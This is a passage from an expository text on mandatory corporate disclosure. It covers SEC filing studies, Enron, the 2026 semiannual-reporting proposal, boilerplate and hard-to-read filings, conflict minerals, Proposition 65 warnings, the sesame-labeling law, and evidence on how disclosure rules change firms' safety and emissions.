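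Gains this large are hard to reconcile with the view that the market had already supplied all the disclosure worth having. The estimates cannot show how much of the gain was new wealth and how much was a transfer from insiders, who may have been overpaying themselves or trading on private information. Outside shareholders benefit either way, but only new wealth makes the economy richer. The wide range of estimates also shows how much the result depends on the choice of comparison.

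Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz (2005) studied much smaller companies in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*. The OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic market for shares too small for the main exchanges, had quoted many companies that filed nothing with the SEC. From 1999, a new rule required every company quoted there to file. About three-quarters of the non-filing companies left, mostly for the Pink Sheets, a market that did not require reports. Investors in the companies that left had no more information than before, and their shares were harder to sell.

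The companies that stayed and began to file became easier to trade. Companies that had been filing all along also became easier to trade, and their share prices rose, although their own duties had not changed. They apparently gained because other companies began to disclose, or because companies that would not disclose left. This is evidence for the benefit to others that Easterbrook and Fischel described.

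The two studies are consistent with each other. A reporting rule protects investors only in the companies that remain subject to it. The companies affected in 1964 were large enough to bear the cost and could not easily escape the law, and their shareholders gained. Many Bulletin Board companies were too small to bear the cost and could move to a market where the rule did not apply.

### Whether professionals read the filings

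Filings can protect investors through prices only if at least a few people read them attentively. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald (2017) counted requests for annual reports, or 10-Ks, in the logs of EDGAR, the SEC's free online database. After removing requests that appeared to come from automated programs, they found that an average company's 10-K received only 28.4 requests over the day it appeared and the day after.

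Twenty-eight readers is very few for a document that may take a company months to prepare. But the count omits people who read the report on the company's own website or through a commercial data service, as large funds often do. Loughran and McDonald also excluded automated requests, some of which came from traders' computers. Even 28 readers may be enough to affect the price if one of them manages a billion dollars. The count is better evidence that ordinary shareholders don't read filings than that filings don't affect prices.

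*Lazy Prices*, by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen (2020), tested whether share prices reflect changes in company filings. Companies usually prepare a report by editing the previous one, so most of the text stays the same from year to year. Cohen and colleagues used four standard measures of text similarity to compare US annual and quarterly filings from 1995 to 2014 with the same company's filings a year earlier. They then tracked an imaginary portfolio that bought shares in the companies whose text had changed least and sold short shares in those whose text had changed most.

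Prices hardly moved when the new reports came out, which suggests that investors weren't comparing them with the old ones. Over the following months the portfolio earned roughly 0.3 to 0.6 percent a month after standard adjustments for risk, whereas it would have earned nothing unusual if prices had adjusted right away. When Cohen and colleagues looked only at changes to the risk factors, the section on what could go wrong for investors, the figure reached 1.88 percent a month, more than 22 percent a year. Changes in the text also predicted lower profits and bankruptcies.

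In February 2010, for example, the medical equipment maker Baxter published an annual report with new wording about regulators' concerns over its infusion pumps. The share price did not move in response to the report, but fell that spring when the problems became news. Anyone who bought shares in between paid too much, although the warning was public and free.

*Lazy Prices* finds that changes in the wording of company filings predict bankruptcy, so the filings do contain information, even though much of the text is boilerplate. Prices also absorb that information more slowly than the simplest account of the market assumes. An investor trading on these changes would not have kept all of the returns, because trading and short selling cost money. The sample also ends in 2014. A language model can now compare two annual reports for almost nothing, and if enough funds do this, the delay should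 have shortened.

### What Enron's filings revealed

Enron, an energy trader, was among the largest companies in the United States by revenue when it went bankrupt in December 2001. Critics of disclosure often cite it as a company that had told investors most of what they needed to know. Malcolm Gladwell (2007) made this argument in *Open Secrets*, an essay for The New Yorker. In 2000 the Wall Street Journal reporter Jonathan Weil followed up a tip by reading Enron's public filings. He saw that much of its profit was its own estimate of what it would earn over many years from contracts it had just signed, and that far less cash was coming in. Weil published his findings that September, when the shares were close to their peak. Jim Chanos, who ran a short-selling fund, read the article, studied the filings himself and bet against the company. In 1998 a group of business students at Cornell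 had analyzed Enron for a course and recommended selling.

Enron had also disclosed, in notes to its accounts, that it was doing business with partnerships run by one of its senior officers. Gladwell concluded that investors had too much information, in a form that few had the skill or patience to interpret, and that requiring companies to file more pages would not have helped.

Some of the most important facts about Enron were not in its filings. Its board appointed a committee under William Powers, a law school dean, to investigate the partnerships run by Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer. The committee's *Report of Investigation* (2002) found that Fastow had made at least $30 million from them, far more than the board had understood. Enron had also left the debts of one entity, Chewco, out of its accounts on the ground that outsiders had enough of their own money at risk in it,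 when in fact they did not. Prosecutors later showed that Fastow had obtained secret assurances that his partnerships would not lose money on certain deals with Enron. Even a skilled reader could not have found these things in a 10-K. When Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, it removed nearly $600 million of profit from the previous four years.

A careful reader of Enron's filings could see that its profits were doubtful, but not that some were false. The share price is consistent with this, having lost more than half its value in 2001 before the partnership losses came out that October, and then collapsed. The few people who had understood the filings provided very little protection to someone who bought in late 2000, after Weil's article. Better readers might have brought the price down a year earlier, but the hidden agreements were a problem for auditors and prosecutors.

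### The SEC's plan to require fewer reports

On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting public companies replace their three quarterly reports, on Form 10-Q, with one half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S. They would still file the annual 10-K. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) quotes Weil's criticism that investors would get less transparency and fewer updates. The council adds that with fewer observations, investors would take longer to notice a trend in a company's performance.

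As of late 2026, US companies must still report quarterly, as they have since 1970. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) lists a change to half-yearly reporting as a proposed rule. On November 24, a group of Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC overstates the benefits of the change and understates the harms. If the SEC adopts the rule, half-yearly reporting could begin as soon as 2027, according to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts.

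In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) presents semiannual reporting as part of an agenda to encourage companies "to go and stay public." He argues that rigid rules have kept companies and their investors from deciding how often to report. "Let the market decide," he told a conference in May, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Atkins* (2026). Supporters also argue that companies would save money and that managers would feel less pressure to produce short-term results, according to *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a summary of the public comments by the law firm Goodwin.

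The SEC estimates that three quarterly reports cost a company about $330,000 a year and that one half-yearly report would cost $132,000. The $198,000 saving could matter to a company with $20 million in sales, but hardly to Exxon Mobil. Keep It Quarterly's campaign page *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) reports that Exxon Mobil was one of the few companies to write in support of half-yearly reporting. Some commenters doubt that even small companies would save that much. Goodwin notes that companies prepare quarterly figures for their boards anyway, and that many have promised them to lenders.

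Opponents worry most that investors would know less between reports. Insiders would have longer to trade on information that the public lacks, a risk that the SEC acknowledges. Auditors would review a company's accounts once between annual audits instead of three times, so errors could take longer to surface. Keep It Quarterly also points out that chief executives personally certify each quarterly report, and risk prison if they do so falsely, but do not certify press releases. It exaggerates in calling the proposal a "get out of jail free card", because the laws against securities fraud would still apply to anything a company chose to publish.

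#### Reading the comment letters

Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* (2026) puts the public response at more than 200,000 letters and reports Atkins's view that many of the writers had misunderstood the rule, which would be optional. MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* reports that, as of August 8, 99.5 percent of more than 170,000 original letters opposed the plan.

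That figure comes from *SEC Semi-Annual Reporting Proposal Tracker* by Zach (2026), an accounting professor at Ohio State University. Zach had an AI model classify each letter three times under different instructions and took the majority result. In an early batch of 273 letters, all three classifications agreed 86 percent of the time. A second company's model gave the same overall answer as the first for 132 of the 137 letters Zach used to compare the two models. Misclassification is therefore unlikely to explain such a lopsided count.

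The letters are much weaker evidence about whether the rule is a good idea. Many repeat a template, and people who are content with a proposal seldom write in. *Comment letter analyses* (2026), from the University of Texas's C. Aubrey Smith Center, found that 89 percent of the first 310 letters opposed the proposal, but only 40 percent of the 30 it classed as substantive did. The CFA Institute's survey of more than 2,500 members is more informative, because the price mechanism depends on these professional readers. About 70 percent opposed letting companies choose how often to report, and nearly 85 percent were concerned about comparing companies that had chosen differently. But analysts do not pay for the reports they use, so we would expect them to want more.

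#### Whether companies would keep reporting anyway

Atkins's position relies on unraveling, in which professional investors become suspicious of a company that stops reporting every quarter and mark down its shares. Britain, which required quarterly statements from 2007 to 2014, offers some support. AJ Bell, a British investment platform, cites a 2017 CFA Institute study which found that barely 10 percent of UK-listed companies stopped when they could. However, in a more recent CFA Institute survey, quoted by the Keep It Quarterly campaign, fewer than a third of investment professionals expected quarterly reporting to survive as a voluntary practice. The British updates that continue range from detailed accounts to a single line, so a company can avoid suspicion while disclosing little, and investors may then find it hard to compare with its rivals. According to Keep It Quarterly, the US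 drugmaker Eli Lilly has already said that it expects to stop filing the 10-Q.

The unraveling argument also leaves out the benefit of a company's disclosures to other companies' investors. Goodwin notes that the SEC recognizes that investors use one company's results to judge its competitors, suppliers and customers, so if some companies stop reporting quarterly, prices could become less accurate even for those that continue. A company deciding whether to stop has no reason to consider that loss.

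One compromise under discussion would limit the option to smaller companies. They would save the most relative to their size, but they also have the fewest analysts following them, and Simon's results suggest that mandatory disclosure most helps buyers of little-known shares. Exempting only the largest companies would be safer for investors, since journalists and analysts follow them constantly, but the saving would be negligible for companies of that size.

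Requiring fewer reports is also unlikely to bring many companies to the stock market. The number of US listed companies fell from more than 8,000 in 1996 to roughly 4,000 in 2024, but reporting costs are only one possible cause. Xiaohui Gao, Jay Ritter and Zhongyan Zhu (2013), in *Where Have All the IPOs Gone?*, argued that small companies had come to earn more by selling themselves to larger ones than by growing alone. Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa (2020), in *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs*, attributed much of the decline to legal changes in the 1990s that made it easier to raise large sums privately. NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, similarly objects in its comment letter that policies that expand private markets would erode any gain in listings from dropping the quarterly report.

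#### Changes to what the reports contain

The SEC is also reconsidering what company filings must contain. It has been reviewing Regulation S-K, its main list of those requirements, since January 2026, when it asked for comments. Ho (2026), in *SEC’s Atkins says no-action policy shift yields few proxy season disruptions*, reported in July that a proposal was planned for the fall. Atkins favors a "materiality overlay", which would let a company omit any listed item that is not material to its investors. He expects market forces to lead companies to disclose anything else investors want.

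Such a rule could make reports shorter and important changes easier to spot. But the company would decide what to omit, and a reader could not tell whether an item was left out because it was trivial or because the managers had taken too favorable a view of it. An omission is easier to notice under a fixed list. Atkins told company officials that the reform would fail if they kept copying their competitors' filings and retaining outdated text.

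Executive pay is the first large part of the list for which the SEC has published detailed changes. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed on November 13, would focus on the pay of the chief executive and the chief financial officer and cut back the required tables. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) says that if the SEC adopts the rule in 2027, most companies could use it from 2028 and would have to from 2029. The current requirements apply until then.

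A September SEC proposal would affect readers outside the financial industry more directly. It would end the federal rule that makes companies publish certain shareholders' proposals before a vote, and drop the separate duty to send shareholders an annual report, since the 10-K already contains the financial information. Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* objects that reporters use the shareholder proposals to investigate supply chains and pollution, and that the annual report is usually easier to find and read than the 10-K. Losing the annual report might leave a local journalist without any version she can follow, though it would matter little to an analyst with a data service.

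## How firms comply without informing anyone

A company can comply with every line of a disclosure rule and still tell its readers very little. Whatever the SEC requires, companies write the reports themselves, usually with their lawyers. A company that leaves out a risk can be sued if the risk comes true, but it seldom gets into trouble for listing a risk that never mattered or describing a real one vaguely. Clear writing may also help its competitors and worry its investors.

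### Wording that fits any company

An annual report might warn that "we may be unable to retain key employees", which is boilerplate because it is true of almost every business. The IRRC Institute, a research group, reviewed the risk factors of 50 large companies and found them typically vague and repetitive, according to Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape*. The SEC has asked for concise, specific risk factors since 2005, when it made them a standard part of the annual report.

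Companies have a legal reason to ignore that advice. A 1995 law protects them from lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong, as long as they include "meaningful" warnings. Congress explained in its report on the law that boilerplate would not qualify. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2018) tested whether judges and SEC staff hold companies to this standard.

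In 144 lawsuits in which a judge ruled on whether a company's warnings were good enough, judges were less likely to fault risk factors that were longer and less specific. One judge, dismissing a suit against Motorola, noted that its risk factors ran to more than eight pages. Another approved a company's wording because it was virtually identical to wording that an appeals court had already accepted. Vagueness helps the company because a warning about "supply problems" covers a fire, a strike or a supplier's bankruptcy, not just one supplier's debts.

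The second test used 33,725 company-years. In 1,607 of them, the SEC had written to the company about its risk factors. Companies whose wording resembled that of others in their industry were less likely to get a letter. Cazier and colleagues also read 200 of the letters and found that SEC staff asked companies to add a risk factor in 57 and to remove one in only 7. A lawyer who noticed this pattern would add more risks and copy the wording from a competitor. The results are correlations, though, and a company with ordinary risks may write like its competitors and also give the SEC little to ask about.

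To measure boilerplate, the researchers collected the three-word phrases that companies in an industry often use and calculated how much of each company's text consisted of sentences full of them. They separately counted names and numbers, which make a passage specific. Their method suggests a test that a reader can do without software, which is to put a competitor's name in place of the company's and see whether anything in the paragraph becomes false.

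Generic warnings can leave ordinary investors less prepared than specific ones. In an experiment by Arikan (2022), non-professional investors who already had some information about a risk in mind reacted less to a generic warning than to a specific one, and were more surprised after the generic warning when the risk came true.

#### The case for standard wording

Standard wording can still be accurate, and it saves money. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate* points out that lawyers, compliance staff and independent directors all review a fund's disclosures, so they must all agree to any new sentence. Wording the SEC has already accepted also acquires a settled meaning, much like a technical term. Investors ultimately pay for the lawyers, so they gain something when a fund reuses a good paragraph.

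Boilerplate does not always protect the company that uses it. Facebook warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data, even though it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue on the ground that presenting the misuse as only a possibility was misleading. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

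Risk factors also give markets some information. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) found that share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports whose risk factors contained a larger number of specific details. Analysts also seemed better able to judge those companies' risks. Companies with more to lose from informing competitors were less specific, so some vagueness protects trade secrets and has little to do with lawsuits. Other studies that Cazier and colleagues review found that longer risk sections were associated with more volatile share prices and a higher cost of capital, and that risk factors could predict bad events at particular companies. One of those studies found that the market's reaction to unexpected risk factors had weakened in recent years.

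These findings can be reconciled with the complaints about boilerplate, because most of a risk section may be padding even if a few sentences matter. The hypothetical portfolio in *Lazy Prices* profited by tracking changes in the wording, but someone who reads only one year's report, even in full, cannot see those changes.

### Prose that is hard to read

A company with bad results has a reason to make them hard to follow, because investors may then react more slowly. Feng Li (2008) looked for signs of this in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*. He used the Fog index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

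Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables).

A report with 25 words per sentence and 24 percent long words scores 19.6 on the Fog index, about the reading level of a doctoral student. Li found that companies with lower earnings published longer reports with higher Fog scores. Among profitable companies, those with more readable reports also had longer-lasting profits.

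Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald criticized the index in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (2014) for treating words like "company" and "management" as difficult because they have three or more syllables, even though investors know them well. If one word in 25 of the report above is "company", changing each to "firm" would lower its score from 19.6 to 18 without making anything clearer. Loughran and McDonald proposed using file size instead. Samuel Bonsall and colleagues objected in 2017 that file size mostly reflects things like formatting code and images.

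A better index would not show why the prose is difficult. In a discussion of Li's paper, Robert Bloomfield (2008) observed that bad news may simply take more explaining. A company that closes a factory has to describe the closure, the payments to workers and the factory's loss in value, while a rise in sales may need only one sentence.

Brian Bushee, Ian Gow and Daniel Taylor (2018) tried to separate the two explanations in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*. They studied conference calls in which managers discuss results with analysts, and used the complexity of the analysts' language to estimate how complicated the subject was. Investors seemed better informed where managers' language was complex in step with the analysts'. The remaining complexity was associated with less well-informed investors, as one would expect if managers were obscuring something. Deliberate obscurity therefore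 probably explains part of Li's correlation, but a high Fog score is poor evidence that any particular company is obscuring something. A reader can learn more by checking whether a company explains its successes plainly and its losses in long, abstract sentences in the same report.

### Bad news when few people are watching

A disclosure rule usually sets a deadline but lets the company choose the day and hour. In *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements* (2015), Ed deHaan, Terry Shevlin and Jacob Thornock found that companies with bad earnings tended to announce them after the market had closed, on days when many other companies were reporting, and with less advance notice. Those announcements received less attention.

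The evidence is mixed on whether firms can bury bad news by releasing it on a Friday, the traditional day for doing so. *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (Stefano DellaVigna and Joshua Pollet, 2009) found that the immediate price reaction was 15 percent weaker on Fridays than on other weekdays, and the delayed reaction 70 percent stronger. *Are Friday Announcements Special?* (Roni Michaely, Amir Rubin and Alexander Vedrashko, 2016) replied that the companies that report on Fridays are different, and that investors react weakly to them on other days too. DeHaan and colleagues found that managers did release bad news on Fridays but that attention was no lower then, so some managers may be using a tactic that doesn't work.

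An evening release can also be innocent, since it gives everyone a night to read the results before trading resumes. A change of habit is more suspicious, such as when a company that has always reported on a Tuesday morning reports late on a busy Thursday. Anyone can check for such changes by comparing this year's date, hour and length of notice with last year's.

### Reporting that the company does not know

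The US conflict-minerals rule allows a company to comply by reporting that it could not determine where its metals came from. Congress ordered the rule in 2010 because armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) were profiting from tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold. Companies that use these metals must ask about their origin. If the metals may have come from the DRC or a neighboring country, the companies must investigate further and file a fuller report.

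Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checked a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) estimates that 94 percent of companies investigated further and that 62 percent of those, about 590 companies, still could not determine whether their minerals came from the region. Only 15 percent of those that investigated could tell whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of them reported that the minerals had not.

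Finding a definite answer can cost a company more than remaining uncertain. In 2014 an appeals court held that the government could not force companies to declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", because the requirement violated their freedom of speech. SEC staff then advised that a company needed an independent audit only if it chose to call a product "DRC conflict free". None of the 100 sampled companies did so, and only seven of all 1,017 filed an audit. In 2017 the staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the further investigation, although the SEC itself could still act.

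Many companies that say they cannot determine the source of their minerals are probably telling the truth. A company may have about 1,000 suppliers, and in the 2023 reports an estimated 43 percent of companies said their suppliers had given incomplete or inaccurate answers. Smelters treat their sources as commercial secrets, and smugglers move much of the region's gold. Companies have not clearly become better at tracing minerals with practice. GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016) put the share of investigating companies that could not determine the source at 67 percent in 2015, and GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2023) put it at 53 percent in 2022. The share later rose to 62 percent, but the samples are small enough that the rise may be due to chance.

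A reader can judge a company's effort by whether it reports how many suppliers answered, how many of its smelters passed an outside audit, and what it did about those that did not. One company dropped every smelter that did not meet the audit standard. Its example weakens the excuse of a company that blames its suppliers in the same words each year and keeps buying from them.

GAO found no evidence that the rule had achieved its larger aim of reducing violence in the eastern DRC. It found that violence had spread around small gold mines, perhaps because gold is easier to smuggle than the other metals. The SEC disputed some of these findings and the methods behind them. A bill to repeal the rule, U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 7085* (2026), reached the full House in March, but companies still had to file by June 1, according to Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026*.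 In June, leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained to the president that the rule had helped drive American companies out of the region and given ground to China.

### Warnings on everything

A company that is unsure whether its product is dangerous can also protect itself by warning that it might be. Even if this is sensible for each company, it can leave all customers worse off.

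Suppose 20 companies each sell a snack bar, and one bar contains a harmful amount of some chemical. Its maker prints a warning. The other 19 bars are safe, but each maker sees a 2 percent chance that a court would disagree. Losing in court would cost $200,000, so leaving the warning off has an expected cost of $4,000. If printing the warning costs each maker only $1,000 in lost sales, all 19 will print it.

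Suppose the harmful bar would do a shopper $60 of damage, and switching to a snack she likes less costs her $5. If the harmful bar alone had a warning, she would avoid it. With 20 warnings, each has a 1 in 20 chance of being true, so the expected damage from a bar is $3. That is less than the $5 cost of switching, so she ignores all the warnings, including the true one. She would do the same with any number of warnings above 12.

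No company can fix this alone. If one company with a safe bar removes its warning, it takes on a $4,000 risk, and 19 warnings remain, which is still too many. Once shoppers ignore the warnings, printing one no longer reduces sales, so companies have even less reason to leave it off. But a shopper who could die from the harmful bar has to heed every warning and give up 19 bars she could safely have eaten.

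California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, creates similar incentives. A business with at least ten employees must warn people before exposing them to any of more than 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $2,500 a day. Private citizens can sue and keep a quarter of the penalty, and courts can make the business pay the plaintiffs' legal fees. A business need not warn people if the exposure is low enough, but it has to prove this. Testing a product and defending the result in court may cost far more than a sign, and the law does not penalize unnecessary warnings.

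The usual threshold for a cancer warning is one extra case among 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. About 40 percent of Americans develop cancer at some point, so a warning can be correct on a product that raises that risk from 40 percent to 40.001 percent, and the same wording can appear on a much more dangerous product.

Coffee is the best-known example of how the burden of proof works. Roasting produces acrylamide, which is on the list, and in 2010 a small nonprofit sued Starbucks and dozens of other sellers. Some settled and agreed to post warnings. In 2018 a judge ruled against the rest because they had not proved that coffee's benefits outweighed the risk. For a time, the safest legal course was to warn customers about a danger that the state did not believe existed. The state exempted coffee the next year, after the World Health Organization's cancer agency had found inadequate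 evidence that drinking it causes cancer.

Standard Proposition 65 warnings used to omit the name of the chemical, so readers had nothing to look up. Since 2018 the full-length warning has had to name at least one chemical, and the short version must do so by 2028. Shoppers can now look up the chemical on the state's website, but they still won't learn how much of it the product contains. Proposition 65 has also led some manufacturers to remove listed chemicals, a benefit that shoppers can't see from the warnings.

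### The bakers who added sesame

About 1.6 million Americans are allergic to sesame, which manufacturers could once list on food labels under words such as "spices". The FASTER Act of 2021 made sesame the ninth major allergen in US law. From January 1, 2023, manufacturers had to name sesame on the label of any food containing it and control cross-contact, its accidental spread into other foods. Families who had campaigned for the law expected to find safe bread more easily.

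Some large bakeries responded by adding sesame to bread that had never contained it. Before the law took effect, Pan-O-Gold, which supplies shops and schools in the Midwest, announced that it would add sesame flour, according to Allergic Living's *Bread Suppliers ‘Adding Sesame’ as Seed Becomes Top Allergen* (2022). The Columbian's *Sesame is being newly added to some foods* names Olive Garden, Chick-fil-A and Wendy's among the restaurant chains that did the same.

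A bakery that makes both sesame buns and plain ones had four options:

- It could keep sesame out of the plain buns by cleaning thoroughly or building a separate production line. The seeds are small and light and get into crevices, so this is expensive, and a trace could still lead to a recall.
- It could print "may contain sesame". The statement is voluntary and does not excuse poor controls. The American Bakers Association told Congress that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) typically expects a recall for traces even when the label has this warning.
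- It could list sesame as an ingredient without adding any. The FDA treats this as false labeling, and in 2024 it sent a warning letter to Bimbo Bakeries for listing allergens that its products did not contain, as Food Safety Magazine reported.
- It could add a little sesame flour and list it. The label would then be true, and a stray seed would no longer matter.

Bakeries had to label sesame and also control cross-contact with it. Adding sesame to their products was a cheap, legal and easy way to avoid the second duty. The labeling duty alone would not have led them to do this.

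NPR's *A sesame allergy law has made it harder to avoid the seed* reports that Priscilla Hernandez, whose 11-year-old son is allergic to sesame, learned only by checking the company's website that their favorite bagel shop had begun adding sesame flour to the egg bagels he liked. Sesame flour is harder to notice than seeds, and customers seldom reread the label of a bread they have bought for years. Robert Earl of Food Allergy Research & Education (FARE), a patient group, told The Columbian that people had reported allergic reactions to restaurant food that used to be safe. These reports show that the new recipes can hurt people, but they don't establish how often this happens.

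The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, asked the FDA to forbid the practice. The agency refused in July 2023. Its commissioner, Robert Califf, said he didn't think anyone had foreseen that the law would reduce the supply of safe products, according to Healio's *Advocacy groups disappointed in FDA sesame allergen decision* (2023). But FARE says that Kellogg's, Hostess and Pearson's had earlier added peanut flour to products, and labeled it, to avoid complying with the previous allergen law. In September 2023 the FDA published draft guidance on preventing cross-contact and encouraged companies to follow it instead of adding sesame, but acknowledged that adding and declaring sesame complied with the law.

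The bakers' association proposed a threshold, an amount of sesame too small to harm most allergic people. A bakery whose plain buns stayed below it could leave sesame out of both the recipe and the label. FARE was open to the idea, and the Australian food industry already uses such thresholds. The FDA held public meetings on them in February 2026. Allergic Living's *FDA Weighs Moving Food Allergen Warnings to Thresholds System* (2026) reports that the agency is considering one standard warning for foods above the threshold, to replace the various "may contain" statements. Bloom's *The End of "May Contain" Confusion?* (2026) reports that an international expert panel made a similar proposal in October.

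The recalls that bakers are trying to avoid still happen. On October 22, WinCo Foods recalled hoagie rolls over undeclared sesame, according to FDA's *WinCo Foods LLC Issues Allergy Alert on Undeclared Sesame in Hoagie Rolls* (2026). A threshold for declaring sesame would make some recalls unnecessary and give bakers a reason to take sesame back out. But the few people who react to even smaller amounts could no longer treat a label without a warning as a sign that the bread was safe.

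## How reporting changes what firms do

Some bakers responded to a labeling law by adding sesame to their recipes, which made life harder for people with allergies. The effect of a report on a firm's conduct therefore needs separate evidence. A firm may ignore the report's readers, or it may improve its record by doing something harmful. It may also behave better even when hardly anyone has read the report.

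*Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, a law review article, argues for judging a disclosure by its aim. Some disclosures are meant to help people choose among the products already on sale, and others are meant to make sellers improve their products. If every restaurant had an A for hygiene, the grades would not help diners choose, but they would still have succeeded if restaurants had made their kitchens cleaner to earn an A.

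### The cycle from reader to firm

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) compared fifteen American disclosure policies and three international ones to learn why some work. They began as skeptics but came to think that some of the policies were clearly effective and others were costly failures. For a policy to work, according to their "action cycle," people must use the published facts in their choices, and the company must then notice that those choices have changed, work out why, and reduce the risk that the policy was aimed at.

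Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) concluded in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* that a policy works when the new information becomes embedded in decisions that people and companies already make. They call embedding on both sides the most important condition for success. A diner sees a restaurant's hygiene grade on the door just as she is deciding whether to go in, and the owner can see from the nightly takings how customers respond. If a shop loses customers after a bad report but its manager blames the weather, the loss will not lead the shop to improve.

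The color-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 failed because, although the public heard when the threat level rose, millions of people didn't know what to do about it. Late-night comedians were soon joking about the alerts.

Fung and colleagues also found that disclosure systems are more likely to weaken over time than to improve. In the systems that grew stronger, organized groups represented readers, at least some of the disclosing companies benefited, and the content was easy to understand. Weil and colleagues advise against disclosure when there is no agreed measure of the problem, when officials cannot explain the risk clearly, or when the agency lacks the capacity to run the system. They prefer a ban where uneven responses would leave some people in serious danger, as with mercury in food. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues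 (2026) see the same weakness in rules on AI training data, where disclosure may not lead developers to change their practices.

### Firms that improve before the public responds

In the action cycle, disclosure changes what firms do by changing readers' choices, but some of the best results came from firms whose customers had little choice. Since 1998, water utilities have had to give their customers a yearly report on contaminants, which the larger utilities must mail to every household. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 Massachusetts utilities from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the rule reduced the larger utilities' violations of drinking-water standards by 30 to 44 percent, and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent. Managers may have dreaded mailing bad news to every household, or they may have started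 to watch the figures more closely because they had to publish them.

Factories responded even earlier to a 1986 law that made them report their releases of toxic chemicals. Before the first reports came out, some large companies pledged to cut their releases by as much as 90 percent, according to an essay in The Regulatory Review. The actual reduction is harder to measure because a factory has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a threshold amount, so a small cut in use can remove all its releases of that chemical from the record. In *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Bennear estimated that such removals could account for up to 40 percent of the decline that Massachusetts factories reported.

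#### Mine safety in financial reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded that summer by requiring mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their safety records in those reports. They also had to announce within four business days any order from a federal inspector about an imminent danger. The rule revealed almost nothing new, because the records were already on the mine-safety regulator's website, but it put them in a document that investors read and executives sign.

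In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. After the rule, citations for safety violations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines. Output per hour fell by about 0.9 percent, which suggests the mines were spending time on safety. Christensen and colleagues also found that mutual funds reduced their holdings in a company after it announced an imminent-danger order.

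Mines report their own injuries, so a company embarrassed by its injury count could report fewer. A company has much less control over citations, which federal inspectors write, so the fall in both injuries and citations makes a real improvement more likely. The effect of the disaster itself is harder to rule out. It happened at a mine owned by a listed company, Massey Energy, and other listed owners might have become more careful even without the rule. Christensen and colleagues ran further tests, which suggested that the reporting rule was responsible, but they could not assign the rule to mines at random.

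#### Carbon emissions

Britain began requiring its listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports in 2013. Benedikt Downar, Jürgen Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance*, measured the effect with records from the European Union's carbon market, which already required large plants to account for their emissions. They could therefore compare emissions before and after the rule without relying on the companies' new reports. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8 percent relative to those of similar companies elsewhere in Europe, and their gross margins did not change significantly.

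As with the mines, much of the information was already public, but spread across individual plants. Shareholders can more easily compare a total in the annual report with the previous year's, and a director has to sign off on it. The estimate is less certain because Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for electricity generators in 2013.

Disclosure may also prompt such cuts by letting managers compare their plants with competitors'. Sorabh Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that US facilities reduced emissions by 7.9 percent after a federal program published their figures, in a pattern that suggested managers were making this comparison. A manager who learns that a similar plant emits a fifth less has found a possible saving on fuel, which is a reason to cut emissions even without public pressure.

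However, the American program covered mainly large emitters. Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found signs that companies owning both reporting and non-reporting plants shifted emissions to the plants that did not report. If so, the published figures exaggerate the climate benefit.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

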